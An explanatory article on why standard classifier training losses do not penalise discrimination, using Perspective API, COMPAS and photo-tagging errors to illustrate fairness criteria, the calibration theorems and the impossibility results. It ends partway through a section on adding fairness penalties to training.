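# Why training losses do not penalise discrimination, and how discriminatory classifiers are repaired

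## Classifiers, labels and discriminatory output

A classifier is a model that assigns an input to one of a fixed set of categories. Banks use classifiers to sort loan applicants by risk, employers to screen applications, phone makers to tag what is in a photograph, and websites to find abusive comments. Programmers build a classifier from examples instead of writing the sorting rules by hand. Each example has a label, which is the category someone has already recorded as the right one. A training procedure then adjusts the model until its outputs match the labels as closely as possible.

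Classifiers can produce discriminatory output, meaning output that treats people worse because of their race, sex or another characteristic protected by law or a policy. People who share such a characteristic form a protected group. Output can be discriminatory even if nobody wrote a discriminatory rule and the model never receives the characteristic as an input.

### From a comment to a decision

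Perspective API, a comment filter that the Google unit Jigsaw launched in 2017, scores text for "toxicity". It is a good example because so much of its construction is public. *Bye Bye PERSPECTIVE API* (Hartmann, Tonneau and colleagues, 2026) reports that it handled 500 million requests a day at its peak and that publishers such as the New York Times built it into their comment systems. It stays in service until December 31, 2026, according to Jigsaw's *Sunset Announcement and Transition Period*.

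*Measuring and Mitigating Unintended Bias in Text Classification* (Dixon, Li and colleagues, 2017) used 127,820 comments from the talk pages where Wikipedia's editors discuss articles. Human raters had marked each comment as toxic or non-toxic.

Annotation guidelines are the written instructions that tell raters which label to give. Rieder and Skop (2021), in *The fabrics of machine moderation*, pieced together how this worked at Jigsaw. The guidelines contained a definition of "toxic", eight examples and a four-point scale from "very toxic" to "not toxic". Jigsaw first tested the crowd workers on comments with known answers. The workers then rated each comment without seeing the conversation around it.

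Small differences in the wording of such guidelines can change which comments are labelled toxic. Jigsaw publicly defined a toxic comment as one that was rude, disrespectful or unreasonable *and* likely to make people leave a discussion. Hartmann and colleagues point out that raters could apply the label if *either* condition held. The model was trained on the raters' version, under which a crude joke that drives nobody away is toxic, although it is not toxic under the public definition.

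At least ten workers rated each comment, and Jigsaw merged their ratings into one label. If the label is only toxic or non-toxic, it does not show whether the raters agreed or were split.

The software then trains a neural network. It turns each word into a long list of numbers that carries some information about the word's meaning, feeds the lists to the network, and adjusts the network so that its outputs move closer to the labels. The training loss is the average penalty for disagreeing with the labels, and training makes it as small as possible.

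The finished model takes a new comment and returns a score between 0 and 1. Jigsaw described the score as the likelihood that a reader would perceive the comment as toxic, so a comment scored 0.9 is not necessarily nastier than one scored 0.6. The score is also a questionable estimate of that likelihood, because Jigsaw normalised the scores against a set of comments of which half were toxic, and real comment sections contain a much smaller share. In the Wikipedia test data of Dixon and colleagues, for example, 9.6% of comments were labelled toxic.

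A score has no effect until the website picks a threshold, the score above which the output counts as a yes. For example, the Coral Project's *Toxic Comments*, a manual page for an older version of a commenting system that many news sites used, gives a default threshold of 0.8. If a comment scores higher, the writer sees a warning and may edit the comment. If the edited version still scores above 0.8, the system holds it back and a human moderator accepts or rejects it.

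Dixon and colleagues reported that early versions of the model gave the sentence "I am a gay man" an unreasonably high score. A site that deletes everything scoring above its threshold can therefore delete a harmless sentence like this one, even if nobody at Jigsaw or the site wanted that.

### Counting the errors

A harmless comment that the filter flags is a false positive. A toxic comment that it lets through is a false negative. Suppose a site checks the filter on 1,500 comments from each of two groups of writers (the numbers are invented):

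| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Toxic, flagged (true positives) | 400 | 240 |
| Toxic, not flagged (false negatives) | 100 | 60 |
| Not toxic, flagged (false positives) | 100 | 60 |
| Not toxic, not flagged (true negatives) | 900 | 1,140 |
| All comments | 1,500 | 1,500 |

The selection rate is the share of all comments that the filter flags, which is 33% in group A (500 of 1,500) and 20% in group B (300 of 1,500). The false positive rate is the share of harmless comments that it flags, which is 10% in group A (100 of 1,000) and 5% in group B (60 of 1,200). The false negative rate is the share of toxic comments that it misses, which is 20% in both groups.

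Sources define the false positive rate with different denominators, so it is worth checking which one a quoted rate uses. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Algorithmic Fairness* divides the wrongly flagged cases by all *flagged* cases. On the table above, that gives 20% for each group, and the disparity disappears. The definition here is the usual one in machine learning, and Barocas, Hardt and Narayanan (2022) also use it in *Fairness and Machine Learning*. They warn that "positive" just means whatever the classifier looks for. A positive from a hiring tool is usually good news for the applicant, but a positive from a comment filter or a model that predicts loan defaults is bad news, so the harms of false positives and false negatives are swapped.

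Raising the threshold reduces false alarms but increases misses. Flagging a comment is worthwhile when the expected harm of missing it exceeds the expected harm of a false alarm. If *p* is the true probability that the comment is toxic, this condition is *p* × (harm of a miss) > (1 − *p*) × (harm of a false alarm). If both errors are equally harmful, the right threshold is 0.5. If a false alarm is four times as harmful as a miss, it is 0.8. These thresholds can be applied to a classifier's scores only if the scores are probabilities, which Perspective's are not.

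All these rates also assume that the labels are correct. Suppose the annotators judged group A's way of writing too harshly, and 100 of its 400 "toxic, flagged" comments were harmless. Then the filter wrongly flagged 200 of 1,100 harmless comments, a false positive rate of 18%. The original table would not show this error. *Nuanced Metrics for Measuring Unintended Bias with Real Data for Text Classification* (Borkan, Dixon and colleagues, 2019) states that its own measures assume reliable labels and that this assumption fails in some uses.

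### Three ways of comparing groups

Researchers have proposed dozens of statistical criteria for a classifier that does not discriminate. Barocas and colleagues reduce them to essentially three. In the formulas, *G* is the group, *Y* is the label (1 for toxic, 0 for not), *R* is the score, *Ŷ* is the yes-or-no output after the threshold, and P(A | B) is the probability of A among the cases where B holds.

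Equal selection rates means that the classifier says yes equally often in every group. For all groups *a* and *b*:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *G* = *b*)

The filter in the table fails this criterion, with rates of 33% and 20%. The criterion does not depend on whether the decisions are correct. An employer meets it by hiring the same share of men and women, even if the men are chosen carefully and the women at random.

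Equal error rates, also known as separation or equalized odds, means that false positive rates and false negative rates are both the same in every group:

P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 1 | *Y* = 0, *G* = *b*)

P(*Ŷ* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *a*) = P(*Ŷ* = 0 | *Y* = 1, *G* = *b*)

Here the filter meets the criterion for false negatives but not for false positives. The criterion is meant for checking who is harmed by the filter's mistakes.

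Calibration within groups means that a score has the same literal meaning for everyone. Among the comments in any group that score 0.8, 80% should be toxic, and likewise for every other score *r*:

P(*Y* = 1 | *R* = *r*, *G* = *a*) = *r*

The table has no scores, but a related check for yes-or-no output is the share of flagged comments that are really toxic. This is 80% in both groups (400 of 500 in group A and 240 of 300 in group B), so a moderator can trust a flag equally in either group. But a harmless comment from group A is twice as likely to be flagged, because group A has more comments with the toxic label. At the same 80% reliability, group A's larger number of flags includes more false ones, and they fall on a smaller number of harmless comments.

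A well-known example of this combination is COMPAS, a tool that many US states and localities use to estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. In 2016 the news site ProPublica reported that COMPAS wrongly marked Black defendants as future criminals at almost twice the rate of white ones. Critics focused on these errors, while defenders of the tool pointed out that Black and white defendants with the same score were equally likely to reoffend.

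Statistical measures only describe these disparities, and people disagree about which disparities count as discrimination. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, some scholars doubt that any statistical measure captures fairness.

### Patterns and single degrading outputs

Discriminatory output comes in two forms that require different evidence. One is a pattern across many decisions: the classifier rejects or flags one group more often, or protects it less. *Lost in Moderation* (Hartmann, Oueslati et al., 2025) tested five commercial moderation services, including Perspective, for such patterns, using five million queries drawn from four datasets. The services often relied on identity terms such as "black" to predict hate speech. They flagged too much harmless content related to Black, LGBTQIA+, Jewish and Muslim people, including replies that argued against hate and slurs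 that the targeted group had reclaimed. They also missed hate that avoids the obvious words, especially when it targeted LGBTQIA+ people. The same group can therefore be harmed both by false positives on its members' own posts and by false negatives on posts that attack them.

No single decision reveals a pattern like this. Every classifier makes mistakes, and each of the 100 wrongly flagged comments in group A looks like an ordinary one, as does each of the 60 in group B. A writer whose comment is removed cannot tell from that one error how often such errors happen. The rate cannot be worked out from complaints either, because hardly anyone writes in about a comment that went through, and those comments have to be counted too. The difference is also hard to detect in a small sample. Two wrong flags among 20 harmless comments in one group and one among 20 in the other would also give rates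 of 10% and 5%, but that difference could easily be chance.

The other form is a single degrading output. In PetaPixel's *Dear Apple Photos* (2025), a photographer described searching his photo library for "dog" and finding a portrait of his late grandmother, a Black woman. It was one of many pictures of her in the library. He could not report the mistake in the app, so the portrait would come back with every such search unless he deleted it. In 2015, Google's photo software tagged a Black couple as gorillas.

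We can see what is wrong here without knowing the error rate, because the error would be degrading even if it were extremely rare, and equally rare in every group. Philosophers distinguish comparative complaints (others were treated better than I was) from non-comparative ones (I was treated worse than a person is owed, whatever happened to anyone else). The grandmother's case supports a non-comparative complaint by itself. It also supports a comparative one, because likening Black people to animals is an old racist insult, and the same mistake about a white sitter would not carry that history. Whether the app makes this mistake *more often* with Black people is a separate question. The photographer suspects it does, but one photograph cannot settle the question, so statistics are needed.

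### A skewed model and an unfair use

Dixon and colleagues distinguish bias in the filter from unfairness in how a website uses it. They say a model has unintended bias when it performs better for comments about some groups than for comments about others, and an application of the model is unfair when it harms people. The same skewed score can cause different harms, or none, depending on what the website does with it.

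A model might give high scores to comments containing the word "gay", whether or not they are toxic. If a site deletes everything above a threshold, people can hardly discuss the subject there, which harms those who want to. If moderators instead review every comment before publication, starting with the highest scores, comments containing the word "gay" reach a moderator first and may appear earlier, which disadvantages people who wrote about something else. If the moderators publish the whole batch at once, the skewed scores may not hurt any commenter.

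Whether a skew causes harmless comments to be flagged depends on both its size and the threshold. Suppose harmless comments normally score up to 0.5 and an identity term adds 0.2. A site with a threshold of 0.8 will flag none of them, but a site using the same model with a threshold of 0.6 will wrongly flag some. If the term adds 0.4, both sites will wrongly flag some. Borkan and colleagues prefer to measure the scores themselves because a test at one threshold can miss a skew that does damage at another, and because some users sort comments by score without setting a threshold.

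Developers of large language models also ran Perspective over their training text and dropped what it flagged. Hartmann and colleagues argue in their 2026 paper that this removed a disproportionate amount of African-American English and of writing by and about LGBTQIA+ people, and left the resulting models worse at understanding both. The filtering deleted no one's comments, so commenters would not notice it, but it harmed later users of the language models.

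Given this distinction, anyone handling a complaint has to ask about both the scores and what happens to people because of them. Either can also be changed. A website that cannot retrain Perspective can still stop deleting comments automatically, and Jigsaw itself advised against fully automated moderation, reasoning that such models will always make some mistakes. But stopping automatic deletion leaves the scores skewed for any other site that sets a threshold.

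## What the training loss rewards and what it leaves out

Programmers usually train a classifier by empirical risk minimisation. In statistics, the risk of a model is its average penalty over the whole population it will serve. Nobody has data on that whole population, so programmers settle for the average over the examples they do have, which is the empirical risk. Training searches for the model *f* that makes this average as small as possible:

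minimise (1/*n*) × Σ ℓ(*f*(*x*ᵢ), *y*ᵢ), summed over the examples *i* = 1, …, *n*

Here *n* is the number of examples, *x*ᵢ is an input such as the text of a comment, *y*ᵢ is its label, *f*(*x*ᵢ) is the model's output, and ℓ is the penalty for one example.

The usual penalty is cross-entropy, which is the negative logarithm of the probability that the model gave to the correct category:

ℓ = −log P(correct category)

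For a yes-or-no label *y* (1 or 0) and a score *f*, this becomes ℓ = −[*y* log *f* + (1 − *y*) log(1 − *f*)]. With natural logarithms, the penalty is 0.11 if the model gave the correct category a probability of 0.9, 0.69 if it gave 0.5, and 2.30 if it gave 0.1. Programmers prefer cross-entropy to a plain count of mistakes because a count stays the same when the model improves slightly, and training works by small improvements.

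Standard training losses contain only inputs, labels and outputs. They have no separate term for a person's group, for harm, or for a norm such as "do not liken people to animals". If group membership is an input feature, the loss treats it like any other feature. Programmers often add a regulariser, a term that discourages extreme parameter values, but it doesn't address groups or harm either. Anyone who wants the training objective to account for these things has to add them, for example as a penalty or a constraint.

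### Small groups weigh little

Suppose the training data come from two groups, A and B, which make up shares α_A and α_B of the examples. The average loss is then the sum of the two groups' own average losses, each weighted by the group's share:

*L*(*f*) = α_A × *L*_A(*f*) + α_B × *L*_B(*f*)

With 900 people in group A and 100 in group B, the weights are 0.9 and 0.1. Suppose there are two possible rules, and each mistake carries a penalty of 1. The uneven rule gets 5% of group A and 30% of group B wrong, which is 45 + 30 = 75 mistakes. The even rule gets 8% of each group wrong, which is 72 + 8 = 80 mistakes. Training selects the uneven rule because it has the lower loss, although its error rate is six times as high for group B as for group A. Group B would have to make up more than 12% of the data for the even rule to have the lower loss.

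The conflict arises only because neither rule does well on both groups. If the same features predicted the label in the same way for everyone, a rule learned mostly from group A would work for group B too. Corbett-Davies and Goel (2018), in *The Measure and Mismeasure of Fairness*, point out that one could then train an accurate model on white men alone. The conflict occurs when features predict the label differently in the two groups, and the model is too simple, or the examples from group B too few, to capture both patterns.

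In *Fairness Without Demographics in Repeated Loss Minimization* (2018), Hashimoto, Srivastava and colleagues use the term "representation disparity" for a low average loss combined with a high loss for a small group. Their main example is speech recognition, which was very accurate overall but made many more errors on minority accents. They also cite similar findings for face recognition and video captioning.

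Retraining can make the disparity worse, because people who get bad results from a product tend to stop using it and no longer supply data for the next version. In the model of Hashimoto and colleagues, the share of a group's users who stay each round depends on the group's loss, and some new users join. If 90 new people join from group A and 10 from group B each round, and users leave at the same rate as the uneven rule above makes mistakes about them, group A settles at 90/0.05 = 1,800 users and group B at 10/0.30, or about 33. Group B's share of the data falls from 10% to under 2%, so its errors count even less in the training loss.

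This can happen even if the groups start out equal. Hashimoto and colleagues simulated two groups of the same size that a model at first classified about equally well. By chance, one group lost slightly more users in the early rounds. The retrained models then favoured the larger group, so more users left the smaller one, and after 500 rounds it had almost disappeared from the data.

### Every wrong answer costs the same

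Cross-entropy depends only on the probability the model gives to the correct category. Suppose a photo tagger gives "person" a probability of 0.1 for a portrait. The loss is 2.30 whether the other 0.9 went to "statue" or to "dog", even though the first tag is a silly mistake and the second is degrading.

Researchers in computer vision ran into this problem for reasons unrelated to discrimination. In *Making Better Mistakes*, Bertinetto, Mueller and colleagues (2019) give the example of a self-driving car, for which mistaking a person for a tree is much worse than mistaking a lamppost for a tree. They also graded the mistakes of well-known image classifiers by how distantly related the true and predicted categories were in WordNet, a large hierarchy of nouns. Newer classifiers made far fewer mistakes, but the mix of mild and severe ones had hardly changed.

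Bertinetto and colleagues built the hierarchy into the loss. The probability of "Labrador", for example, is P(animal) × P(dog, given animal) × P(Labrador, given dog), with one factor for each step down the tree. Ordinary cross-entropy is the sum of the negative logarithms of these factors. Bertinetto and colleagues gave more weight to the terms near the top, so confusing an animal with a lamppost is penalised more than confusing a Labrador with a poodle. Another version of their method spreads the label over related categories, so that a near miss gets partial credit. According to *Learning Hierarchy Aware Features for Reducing Mistake Severity* (2022), both methods make mistakes milder but more frequent.

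Similarity in a hierarchy is a poor measure of how insulting a mistake is, though. Humans and gorillas are close relatives in a biological family tree, so a loss built on that tree would assign only a small penalty when a Black couple is tagged as "gorillas", as Google's software did in 2015.

The more general tool is a cost matrix, a table with an entry *C*(*j*, *k*) for the cost of answering *j* when the truth is *k*. The best answer is the one with the lowest expected cost:

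choose the *j* that minimises Σ P(*k*) × *C*(*j*, *k*), summed over all categories *k*

Suppose the tagger gives a picture probabilities of 0.5 for "dog", 0.3 for "person" and 0.2 for "statue". Suppose also that the penalty is 20 for tagging a person as a dog and 1 for any other mistake. The expected penalty for answering "dog" is 0.3 × 20 + 0.2 × 1 = 6.2. For "person" it is 0.5 + 0.2 = 0.7, and for "statue" it is 0.5 + 0.3 = 0.8. So the tagger should answer "person", although "dog" is more probable.

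A cost-sensitive loss includes these costs in training. A simple version starts with the cross-entropy and, for each wrong category, adds its cost times the probability the model gave it. If "dog" has a cost of 5 for a portrait and "statue" has none, the penalty for the portrait above is still 2.30 when the 0.9 went to "statue", but 2.30 + 0.9 × 5 = 6.80 when it went to "dog". Minimising this loss pushes the model to move probability away from the degrading tag in particular.

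Some programmers try to get the same effect by changing the mix of training examples so that the category with the more serious errors is more common. In *The Foundations of Cost-Sensitive Learning*, Elkan (2001) worked out the right proportions for two categories, but argued that rebalancing has little effect on what standard Bayesian and decision-tree methods learn.

None of these methods identifies which confusions are harmful. A tagger with 1,000 categories has 999,000 possible confusions, nearly all harmless, and somebody has to identify the harmful ones beforehand and decide how bad they are. Software does not do this by default. The documentation of scikit-learn, a widely used machine-learning library, warns that its default threshold of 0.5 is "most likely not optimal for the task at hand", and its worked example on credit decisions uses a cost matrix that came with the data.

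An ordinary cost matrix is also too coarse to capture some insults, because its entry for tagging a person as a dog is the same for every person. As the grandmother's portrait showed, the same wrong tag can be worse for a Black sitter than for a white one. Capturing that difference would require separate categories or separate costs by group. It is simpler to set the cost high enough for the worst case and apply it to everyone.

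### The labels count as the truth

The training loss penalises disagreement with the label, whether or not the label is right. For inputs the model cannot distinguish, the score that minimises cross-entropy is the share of them labelled "yes".

Suppose 100 comments in a certain dialect are all harmless, but annotators who misread the dialect marked 30 of them as toxic. A model that gives each comment a sensible score of 0.05 has an average loss of 0.93, while one that gives each a score of 0.3 has an average loss of 0.61. So training favours the model that has learned the annotators' prejudice. That model also does better on test data labelled by the same annotators.

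Random annotation errors do less damage of this kind. If the wrong labels are unrelated to the features of a comment, the model has no pattern to learn from them, and they mostly pull its scores toward the middle. But when errors follow a dialect or a topic, the model can learn that pattern.

The same thing happens with labels that come from records. A court wants to know whether a defendant will commit another crime, but the data show only arrests and convictions. Corbett-Davies and Goel note that police arrest Black and white Americans who commit the same offence at different rates, especially for minor offences such as drug use. A model that predicts arrests accurately will therefore tend to overstate the risk that a Black defendant will reoffend. They see no easy solution, since nobody has a record of undetected crimes. Some developers instead predict arrests for violent crime, which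 researchers believe are less distorted. A hospital has a similar problem if it uses patients' past medical costs to label how ill they are.

Equal error rates do not fix problems with the labels, because errors are measured against those same labels. Barocas and colleagues conclude that if people cannot agree on an adequate label, it may be right to stop using a trained classifier for that task.

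### Proxies remain after the protected attribute is gone

Deleting race or sex from the data, a common first idea, does not necessarily prevent discrimination. Training lowers the loss with whatever features predict the label, and many of those features are proxies, which carry information about group membership without naming it. If race helped to predict the label, its proxies will too.

Barocas and colleagues mention that visiting pinterest.com was slightly correlated with being female in the United States. A single visit is very weak evidence of a person's sex, but a browsing history contains many such proxies. Suppose the averages of two equally large groups differ by a fifth of a standard deviation on each of many independent features that follow a bell curve. You could then guess a person's group correctly 54% of the time from one feature, 84% from a hundred, and 98% from 400.

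With that many features, a model trained without the protected attribute can be almost the same as one trained with it. The proxies are also hard to spot by eye. For instance, software can predict a person's sex very accurately from a photograph of the retina. In a comment filter, some proxies are easier to find because they are identity words.

Deleting the proxies as well is seldom practical. As Corbett-Davies and Goel point out, nearly every commonly used feature is somewhat correlated with a protected group, and some strongly correlated ones, such as education in hiring, are legitimate. They also note that the law tends to define a proxy by whether the decision maker intended it as a substitute for, say, race. That definition makes sense for a criterion an employer picks by hand, but little sense for a weight set by a training procedure.

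Deleting the protected attribute can also hurt the people the deletion was meant to protect. Women reoffend less often than men with similar criminal histories. COMPAS scored men and women on the same scale, and in data from Broward County, Florida, fewer than 50% of the women with a score of 7 reoffended, compared with more than 60% of the men. A woman with a 7 was about as risky as a man with a 5. A judge who used the scores without adjusting for sex would have been too harsh on women. Wisconsin uses separate risk tools for men and women for this reason.

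Omitting the protected attribute from the model's inputs is neither necessary nor sufficient for avoiding discrimination. It guarantees only that the model cannot use the attribute directly, which may matter legally.

### Low loss tends to bring calibration

Ordinary training favours one kind of fairness, calibration within groups, which means that a score of 0.8 corresponds to an 80% chance in every group. Liu, Simchowitz and Hardt (2018) proved this in *The implicit fairness criterion of unconstrained learning*. Training needs no explicit constraint to favour calibration, because correcting a miscalibrated score lowers the loss. For example, if 60% of the people with a score of 0.8 have the label "yes", changing their score to 0.6 lowers the loss.

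Their theorem compares a model with the best possible score, the true probability of the label given a person's features *and* group. Call the risk of that ideal score *L*\*. The excess risk of a model *f* is the amount by which its own risk exceeds this, *L*(*f*) − *L*\*, where *L* now stands for the average over the whole population. The calibration gap is the average distance between a person's score and the actual share of "yes" labels among people in the same group with the same score. The theorem bounds the gap:

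calibration gap ≤ 4 × √((*L*(*f*) − *L*\*) / κ)

It applies to losses that meet three conditions. The loss must grow at least as fast as κ times the squared distance between score and label, it must be a Bregman divergence, and the derivative of the expected loss with respect to the score must be zero at the ideal score. Squared error (with κ = 1) and cross-entropy (with a larger κ) meet all three.

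Because of the square root, the guarantee improves slowly. With squared error, an excess risk of 0.01 only limits the gap to 0.4, which is almost useless for a score between 0 and 1. An excess risk of 0.0001 limits it to 0.04. The theorem also has a version for a single group *a*:

calibration gap in group *a* ≤ 2 × √((*L*(*f*) − *L*\*) / (P(*G* = *a*) × κ))

An excess risk of 0.0001 limits the gap to 0.063 for a group that makes up 10% of the population and to 0.2 for a group that makes up 1%, so the guarantee is again weakest for small groups. Liu and colleagues also proved that, in the worst case, no other learning method does substantially better with the same amount of data.

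The excess risk is small only if the model is flexible enough, there are enough training examples, and either the features reveal group membership at least approximately or membership adds nothing to the prediction. Proxies for race or sex defeat the attempt to hide these attributes from the model, but they also help make its scores accurate for each group. The COMPAS scores for women are an example of what can go wrong without that information.

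Liu and colleagues tested the theory on census records of 48,842 people, using logistic regression to predict who earned more than $50,000 a year. The scores were close to calibrated by sex and by race, and only slightly less so when the model did not receive the group attribute. They were also close to calibrated for combinations of race and sex. Barocas and colleagues got a similar result with a different kind of model on newer census data from California, Texas and Florida.

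### Calibration conflicts with equal error rates

Calibration comes at the expense of equal error rates when the base rates differ, that is, when the label "yes" is more common in one group than in another. Suppose a tool gives every defendant a score of 0.8 or 0.2 for the chance of another arrest, and a court treats those with 0.8 as high risk. In group A, half the defendants get each score. In group B, 20% get 0.8 and 80% get 0.2. With 1,000 defendants in each group, the numbers are:

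| | Group A | Group B |
|---|---|---|
| Score 0.8, arrested again | 400 | 160 |
| Score 0.8, not arrested again | 100 | 40 |
| Score 0.2, arrested again | 100 | 160 |
| Score 0.2, not arrested again | 400 | 640 |
| Base rate | 50% | 32% |
| False positive rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 5.9% (40 of 680) |
| False negative rate | 20% (100 of 500) | 50% (160 of 320) |

The scores are perfectly calibrated because, in both groups, 80% of the people with a score of 0.8 and 20% of those with a score of 0.2 are arrested again. Yet among defendants who will not be arrested again, those in group A are more than three times as likely to count as high risk as those in group B. Among defendants who will be arrested again, those in group B are much more likely to count as low risk than those in group A.

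Liu and colleagues have a theorem for this side of the matter as well. They define the separation gap by comparing the average score of people with the same label across groups. Among defendants who are arrested again, for example, the average score is 0.68 in group A and 0.50 in group B. For any loss that meets the conditions above:

separation gap ≥ *C* × *Q* − 2 × √((*L*(*f*) − *L*\*) / κ)

*Q* is the average distance between a group's base rate and the overall base rate. *C* is the share of the variation in the labels that even the ideal score cannot predict. In the example, *Q* is 0.09 and *C* is 0.66. With the best possible scores, the excess risk is zero and the separation gap must be at least 0.06, which is its actual value. The bound requires no gap when *Q* is zero because the base rates are equal, or when *C* is zero because perfect prediction is possible.

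So better training does not remove the disparity. In the census experiment, more training data brought the scores closer to having the same meaning in every group, but the separation gap stayed well above zero.

Kleinberg, Mullainathan and Raghavan (2016), in *Inherent Trade-Offs in the Fair Determination of Risk Scores*, had already proved that a score can meet three fairness conditions at once only if it predicts perfectly or the groups have equal base rates. The conditions are calibration within groups, equal average scores across groups among people with the label "yes", and equal average scores across groups among people with the label "no". The result holds whether people or software assign the scores. A score can nearly meet all three conditions only if its predictions are nearly perfect or the base rates are nearly equal.

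Pleiss, Raghavan and colleagues (2017), in *On Fairness and Calibration*, give a short proof. Let μ be a group's base rate. Let *m* be the average shortfall of the score below 1 among people with the label "yes", and let *h* be the average score among people with the label "no". Both would be zero for a perfect score. The group's average score is then μ(1 − *m*) + (1 − μ)*h*. If the score is calibrated, the average score must equal μ, and the equation simplifies to

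μ × *m* = (1 − μ) × *h*

If *m* and *h* are the same in two groups and are not zero, this equation implies that μ is also the same in both. The only other solution is *m* = *h* = 0, which is perfect prediction.

Chouldechova (2017), in *Fair prediction with disparate impact*, proved a related result for yes-or-no outputs. Let *p* be the base rate and PPV the share of people marked high risk who really do reoffend. For any classifier and any group:

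false positive rate = [*p* / (1 − *p*)] × [(1 − PPV) / PPV] × (1 − false negative rate)

If two groups have the same positive predictive value (PPV) but different base rates *p*, their false positive rates and false negative rates cannot both be equal unless the classifier makes no false positives. In the Broward County data, 51% of Black defendants and 39% of white defendants reoffended, and COMPAS had about the same PPV for both. Even with equal false negative rates, its false positive rate would have had to be about 1.6 times as high for Black defendants as for white defendants. Chouldechova concluded that the disparity ProPublica had found resulted directly from equal PPV and unequal base rates.

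Calibrated scores can still give both groups equal error rates at some thresholds. *Calibration by group, error rate parity, sufficiency, and separation* (2022) points to constructed exceptions of this kind. Suppose group A stays as in the table, but 320 people in group B have a score of 0.5 and the other 680 have a score of about 0.06. With a threshold of 0.4, both groups have false positive and false negative rates of 20%, and the scores are still calibrated. But people marked high risk now have an 80% chance of another arrest in group A and a 50% chance in group B.

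Pleiss and colleagues also found that one can often keep calibration while equalising just one kind of error between groups. But the best way to do this makes the score worse for the better-served group, by replacing randomly chosen members' scores with the group average. Most practitioners would object to that, they say, especially in medicine or criminal justice.

### Whether calibration is enough

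If the criteria conflict, perhaps equal error rates are the wrong goal. Corbett-Davies and Goel argue that decision makers should usually estimate each person's risk as accurately as possible and apply the same threshold to everyone. In the table, every defendant with a score of 0.8 gets the same treatment. The error rates differ because the groups contain different mixes of high-risk and low-risk people, which the court did not create.

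Equalising the error rates can also cause harm. To bring group A's false positive rate down to 5.9% with these scores, the court would have to treat about 350 of the 500 high-scoring defendants as low risk, and about 280 of those would be arrested again. Since most victims of violent crime know the offender, many of the people harmed would come from the defendants' own community.

The philosopher Brian Hedden defends a similar view with a thought experiment in *On Statistical Criteria of Algorithmic Fairness* (2021). Every person gets a coin labelled with its true chance of landing heads, and then goes to one of two rooms. An algorithm predicts heads if the labelled chance is above 0.5. In room A, 12 people have coins marked 0.75 and 8 have coins marked 0.125. In room B, 10 have coins marked 0.6 and 10 have coins marked 0.4. If the coins land as expected, half the people in each room get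 heads. Yet room A has a false positive rate of 30% and a false negative rate of 10%, while both rates are 40% in room B. Nobody has been treated unfairly because of their room, so equal error rates cannot be a requirement of fairness. Hedden examines eleven criteria and rules out all but calibration within groups.

This is a good argument against treating every difference in error rates as proof of discrimination. It is much less help with an actual classifier, because real people's true probabilities are unknown. One reply, summarised by the Montreal AI Ethics Institute, argues that the coin case does not apply to most machine-learning systems in use. Hedden grants that the rooms are unlike race or sex, and that unequal error rates may be *evidence* of unfairness. Barocas and colleagues add that measuring error rates is still useful in practice because it gives decision makers an incentive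 to collect better data for the group that fares worse.

Philosophers disagree about whether fairness requires calibration. *Post Hoc Interventions and Machine Bias*, a chapter on court risk tools, compares these tools with ordinary hiring. It argues that nobody thinks a lack of calibration makes a hiring decision unfairly biased, and that algorithms should not face a different standard. Loi and Heitz (2022), in *Is calibration a fairness requirement*, describe one case in which miscalibration between groups is unfair and another in which it is not.

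Another problem with the idea that calibrated scores "mean the same thing" for everyone is that each person belongs to many groups at once. A score can be calibrated for women and for Black defendants but miscalibrated for Black women, or for Black women under 25. Hu (2024), in *Does calibration mean what they say it means*, shows that only a perfect predictor is calibrated in *every* group, since the people any other predictor gets wrong themselves form a group. The census experiment suggests that calibration can hold roughly for quite a few overlapping groups, which is reassuring in practice. But it does not answer Hu's question of why calibration by race should settle what a score means for a particular person.

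Calibration's most serious weakness is that it is compatible with deliberate discrimination. Corbett-Davies and Goel, who favour accurate scores, give the example of redlining, the illegal practice of refusing loans to people in minority neighbourhoods. Suppose 20% of the applicants from a neighbourhood default. Half of them have good incomes and a 5% chance of defaulting, and the other half have a 35% chance. A bank that looks only at the address gives everyone a score of 0.2, and if it lends only below 0.15, it turns them all away. The bank ignores incomes, which would show that half the applicants are safe. Its scores are still perfectly calibrated by race, as long as Black and white applicants from the same neighbourhood default equally often.

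Calibration is worth checking, since an uncalibrated score will mislead whoever relies on it, but passing the check is weak evidence that a classifier does not discriminate. Liu and colleagues draw much the same conclusion from their own theorem. If ordinary training already tends to produce calibration, then treating calibration as sufficient means accepting ordinary training, including its labels. For example, a score that is perfectly calibrated to arrests is still wrong about crime if the police arrest one group more readily.

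Calibration also does not rule out individual degrading outputs. Suppose a photo app tags some pictures as "dog" with a score of 0.9, and 90% of those pictures show dogs in every group. The other 10% can still include a photo of a person.

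## Adding non-discrimination to the training objective

Programmers can change training to penalise a disparity between groups, cap it, or optimise for the group that fares worst. They can also leave training unchanged and give each group its own threshold afterwards. Standard training software does none of this by default, because people must first choose the groups, the kind of disparity to reduce and the number of extra mistakes they will accept, and must record who belongs to which group.

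### Penalising a disparity

The simplest method adds a second term to the loss:

minimise *L*(*f*) + λ × *D*(*f*)

*L* is the usual average loss, *D* measures a disparity between groups, and λ is a weight the programmer chooses. Setting λ = 0 gives ordinary training.

The two rules from the previous section apply to 900 people in group A and 100 in group B. The uneven rule makes 75 mistakes, with error rates of 5% and 30%. The even rule makes 80, with an error rate of 8% in both groups. If *D* is the gap between the error rates, the objective is 0.075 + 0.25λ for the uneven rule and 0.080 for the even rule. The two are equal at λ = 0.005 / 0.25 = 0.02, and training selects the even rule when λ is higher. A programmer who sets λ to 0.02 accepts one extra mistake per 1,000 people for every five percentage points by which the gap narrows.

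Error rates, like a plain count of mistakes, usually stay the same when the model improves slightly, so the usual training methods cannot use them as *D*, as *Benchmarking Stochastic Approximation Algorithms for Fairness-Constrained Training of Deep Neural Networks* (2025) notes. Programmers therefore use a stand-in that changes smoothly with the scores. They train with several values of λ, measure the real disparity on data held back from training, and keep the smallest λ that brings it under a tolerance. In *Overcoming Fairness Trade-offs via Pre-processing* (2025), the tolerance was one percentage point.

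An early use in a real product comes from Google. Beutel, Chen and colleagues (2019), in *Putting Fairness Principles into Practice*, describe a classifier that predicted whether an item broke a product's policy. Google took action against the user's item if the score was above a threshold, so a false positive harmed an innocent user. Their penalty was the correlation between the score and group membership among acceptable items:

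minimise *L*(*f*) + λ × |correlation between *f*(*x*) and *G*|, with the correlation taken over acceptable items only

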